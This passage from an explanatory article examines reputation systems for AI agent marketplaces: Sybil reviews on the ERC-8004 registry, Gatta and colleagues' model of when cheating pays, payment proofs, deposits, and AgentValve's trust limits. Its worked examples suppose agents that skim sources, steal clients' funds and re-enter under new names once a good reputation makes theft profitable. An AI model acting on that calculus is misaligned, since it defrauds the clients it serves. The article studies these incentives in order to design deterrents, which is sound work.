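| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Reviewed agents with nothing left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

An earlier version of the paper gave 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4% for the last row, so the exact figures are less certain than they look.

Wallets with the same funder may have different owners, and Xiong and colleagues call these groups candidates for coordinated campaigns. Friends may fund each other's wallets. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account, so the method can link strangers unless somebody removes such accounts first. The researchers did exclude funding that came directly from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain. The method can also miss Sybils, because a careful operator can fund each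 wallet from a different source.

The behaviour of particular groups of reviewers is more convincing. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, one account funded 20 reviewers that wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents. These made up about three-quarters of all reviews on that blockchain, and 73% of them gave a score of exactly 70.

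Coordinated reviews are not always dishonest. A company that tests whether agents respond might post its results from many wallets. Liu found that one address wrote 645 of the 980 reviews of the first 10,000 agents, but warned that such concentration does not establish malice. Common labels in that dataset included "liveness" and "reachability", which sound more like automated tests than customer opinions.

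On Ethereum, flagged reviews look like promotion. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points, and by about 16 points for agents with a valid file and a service, which are the ones a client might hire. On Base they made almost no difference to the median, and on BNB Smart Chain they lowered it by 9 points. Much of this activity was probably automatic rating of whatever was in the registry, not an attempt to promote particular agents.

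For a client the distinction hardly matters. Eighty wallets with one owner provide at most one opinion, and the average counts it 80 times.

### When a good name is worth spending

When new names are easy to get, it is also easier for an agent to cheat and come back. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep serving clients honestly or cheat once, lose its reputation and start again.

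Suppose a research agent earns 10 a period and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its name is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If it cheats and starts again under a new name, that name earns nothing for three periods, counting the current one, and 10 a period after that. The new name is worth 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9. Cheating is therefore profitable if the agent can take more than the difference of 27.1 plus the cost of re-entry.

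Sybil reviews reduce that figure. If they let the new name start earning after one period instead of three, the name is worth 90, and cheating is profitable once the gain exceeds the cost of re-entry plus 10, the income the agent would have earned honestly in the current period. A hundred reviews on Base cost about 27 cents. Gatta and colleagues' model omits Sybil reviews, so it probably understates the problem.

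The calculation also assumes that clients always discover the cheating. If they discover it only 30% of the time, the threshold falls from 27.1 to about 15.1, and only 30% of the re-entry cost counts.

So far the amount the agent could steal has been fixed. In the model it grows with reputation, because clients trust a well-regarded agent with more business. A better reputation therefore gives the agent more future income to lose by stealing, but also more to steal.

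Gatta and colleagues work out which effect is stronger when reputations change very slowly, so that a new name stays small for a long time. Let f be the agent's honest fee on each dollar it handles and θ the share of that dollar it could steal. With a discount factor of β, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when

θ > f/(1 − β).

The right side is the value of earning the fee on that dollar of business in every period from now on. With a 6% fee and a discount factor of 0.9, it comes to 60 cents. An agent that could steal 70 cents of each dollar then has more reason to steal as its business grows. With a discount factor of 0.95, the future fees are worth $1.20, so a better reputation gives the agent more reason to stay honest.

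The formula also shows when cheating becomes more profitable than honesty. With the 6% fee, the 70% theft, a discount factor of 0.9 and the baseline re-entry cost, a small agent should stay honest because re-entering the market would cost more than it could steal. Once it handles about 45% of the most business it could attract, it should do better by cheating. Clients who choose the agent with the best record would then be choosing the one most likely to steal from them.

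This fits an agent that holds clients' money or is paid in advance for a large order better than one that sells single summaries. An agent that sells summaries can cheat by skimming the papers, which saves a little work on every job, but it never has the chance to steal a large sum at once.

### Requiring a payment before a review

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every review refer to a real transaction, such as a payment. Many agents accept payment through x402, a standard that lets software pay for a web request with a digital dollar. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 uses. The other reviewers wrote 94.9% of the reviews, though some of them may have used a free service or paid in another way.

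Reviewers can already attach proof of payment, but nobody checks it. On Base, 770 reviews included such proof, and 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among reviews with no evidence. Unchecked proof therefore doesn't help distinguish flagged reviewers from others, and it is still unknown how well checked proof would work.

It is hard to check whether a reviewer paid the agent under review. Of 669 reviews on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 cited a payment into the same escrow account, which holds clients' money until a job is finished. The deposits aren't labeled by job, so an outsider can't tell which agent each one was meant to pay. Payment systems would have to record this before a strict rule requiring proof of payment could work.

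Even a verified payment can be for a fake job. An owner can pay its own agent from a Sybil wallet and get the money back, minus fees. If the fees are 5%, twenty fake jobs at a dollar each cost the owner one dollar. That is far more than the fraction of a cent it now costs to post a review on Base, but still cheap for an agent that hopes to win large orders. The rule would work better against malicious rivals, who would have to buy the service before they could post a bad review and would not get their money back.

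Giving more weight to larger payments would make fake reviews more expensive, but CryptoSlate notes that it also makes big spenders look trustworthy. A genuine client who paid for a research summary may still be unable to judge its quality.

Xiong and colleagues also suggest using the median instead of the average, limiting each label to a fixed scale and capping how much one reviewer can contribute. They found that one reviewer had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times. These changes would stop the review of −155,000 and the repeat reviewer from distorting an agent's score, but a hundred wallets that each leave one plausible score could still distort it. To prevent this, they propose treating all wallets with the same funder as one reviewer, which gives operators a reason to hide where the money came from.

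Among the agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received 70 cents. A fake review costs far less than that, but 70 cents still gives people little reason to cheat, so the registry's figures may not predict how they would behave if large sums were involved.

### Deposits that an agent can lose

In Bittensor, stake buys voting power. Here it is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats.

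Suppose the research agent has to lock up a deposit of 50, which costs it 1 a period because it can't use the money elsewhere. Its honest income falls to 9, its name is worth 90, and a new name is worth 65.6. An agent that cheats loses the 24.4 difference between the two names and the deposit of 50, so cheating now pays only if the gain exceeds 74.4 plus the cost of re-entry, compared with 27.1 before. In the example with the 6% fee, a deposit equal to a tenth of the money the agent handles removes the temptation to cheat, however large that sum is, if locking up the deposit costs no more than 3% a period.

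A deposit deters cheating less when locking up money is costly, because that cost makes an honest name less valuable. Gatta and colleagues show that if the cost per dollar exceeds 1 − β, a larger deposit can increase a busy agent's temptation to cheat. In the slow-reputation case, though, they prove that a larger deposit never makes cheating worthwhile for an agent that would otherwise stay honest, as long as the fee on each dollar exceeds the cost of locking up a dollar. Paying interest on deposits would reduce the problem.

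A deposit can also make honest agents less careful. In the model, better work brings a better reputation, which brings more business. If the deposit grows with the amount of business, each extra dollar of business becomes less profitable. An agent that earns 6 cents per dollar of business and spends 1 cent on the deposit keeps only 5 cents, so it has less reason to do the careful work that attracts business. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for an agent that always stays honest, a larger deposit never increases effort and may lower it. They recommend the smallest deposit that still prevents cheating.

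They find a similar effect for reputation itself. An agent with a higher score has less to gain from raising it further, so it puts in the same effort or less. A longer track record has the opposite effect, because clients respond more to a good score when more evidence supports it.

The model assumes that somebody can tell when to take the deposit. That is straightforward when an agent steals a client's money, but very hard when it has read only the abstracts. Mistaken verdicts would also cost honest agents money. If reviewers wrongly condemn the research agent in one period out of fifty, it loses an average of 1 per period from a deposit of 50, on top of the 1 per period it costs to lock up the money. ERC-8004 leaves these decisions to whoever runs the validation service.

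### Names that are hard to replace

If the research agent could never return after cheating, it would lose the full 100, so it would profit only by taking more than that. To block its return, the registry would have to tie its identity to something scarce, such as a registered company or a verified person. An entry fee is a weaker deterrent. A fee of 50 would raise the threshold for profitable cheating from 27.1 to 77.1, but every honest newcomer would have to pay it too.

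A permanent name doesn't help deter cheating if clients forgive too easily. Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that must restart under a new name with one that keeps its old name and a lower score. For an agent with an established reputation, keeping the name usually makes cheating more attractive, because its long track record survives. If each new period counts for 10% of the score, an agent with a score of 90 that earns a zero for cheating drops only to 81. The punishment depends on how much business the agent loses, and an old name with a lower score may still attract more business than a new name.

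The name also has to stay with the same owner. ERC-8004 tokens are transferable, so a dishonest buyer could buy an agent with excellent reviews and exploit its reputation. A client would need to check when the token was last transferred and give less weight to reviews from before then.

### Limiting what Sybils can take

Zhang and colleagues limit how much money Sybils can put at risk instead of trying to identify them. In their system, AgentValve, each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others. A payment goes through only if one or more chains of trust from buyer to seller have enough unused capacity to cover it.

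Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a dishonest agent, which then creates a thousand Sybils (fake identities) that extend each other unlimited trust. Any payment from an honest buyer to a Sybil still has to pass through one of the two $10 links, so the honest agents can never have more than $20 at risk at once, however much the Sybils praise each other.

A payment reserves capacity along its route until the buyer gives feedback. Positive or neutral feedback frees the capacity for later payments, and negative feedback uses it up permanently.

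Malicious buyers could exploit this by leaving unfair complaints to destroy the trust between honest agents. They would first need a link into the honest part of the network, which they can create only by paying an honest seller and leaving positive feedback. Each unfair complaint uses up some of that link's capacity. AgentValve also limits the length of each chain. If the limit is four links, an attacker can destroy at most $3 of trust between honest agents for every dollar they have paid to honest sellers.

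Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions, with simulated payments and up to 10,000 Sybils. The money at risk stayed within the limit. Authorising a typical payment cost 4 to 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $50 report but not for the tiny payments x402 was designed for.

The system still relies on an initial set of accounts that its designers assume to be honest, and a new supplier pays one of them a fee for its first link. This brings back some of the central control that an open registry was meant to avoid.

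The $20 limit also depends on buyers recognising bad work. If a Sybil sells a $20 summary of a source it only skimmed, a satisfied client leaves positive feedback, which frees the capacity for the Sybil to sell another the following week. AgentValve limits how much honest agents can have at risk at any moment, but not how much they can lose over a year to a supplier whose faults they never notice.
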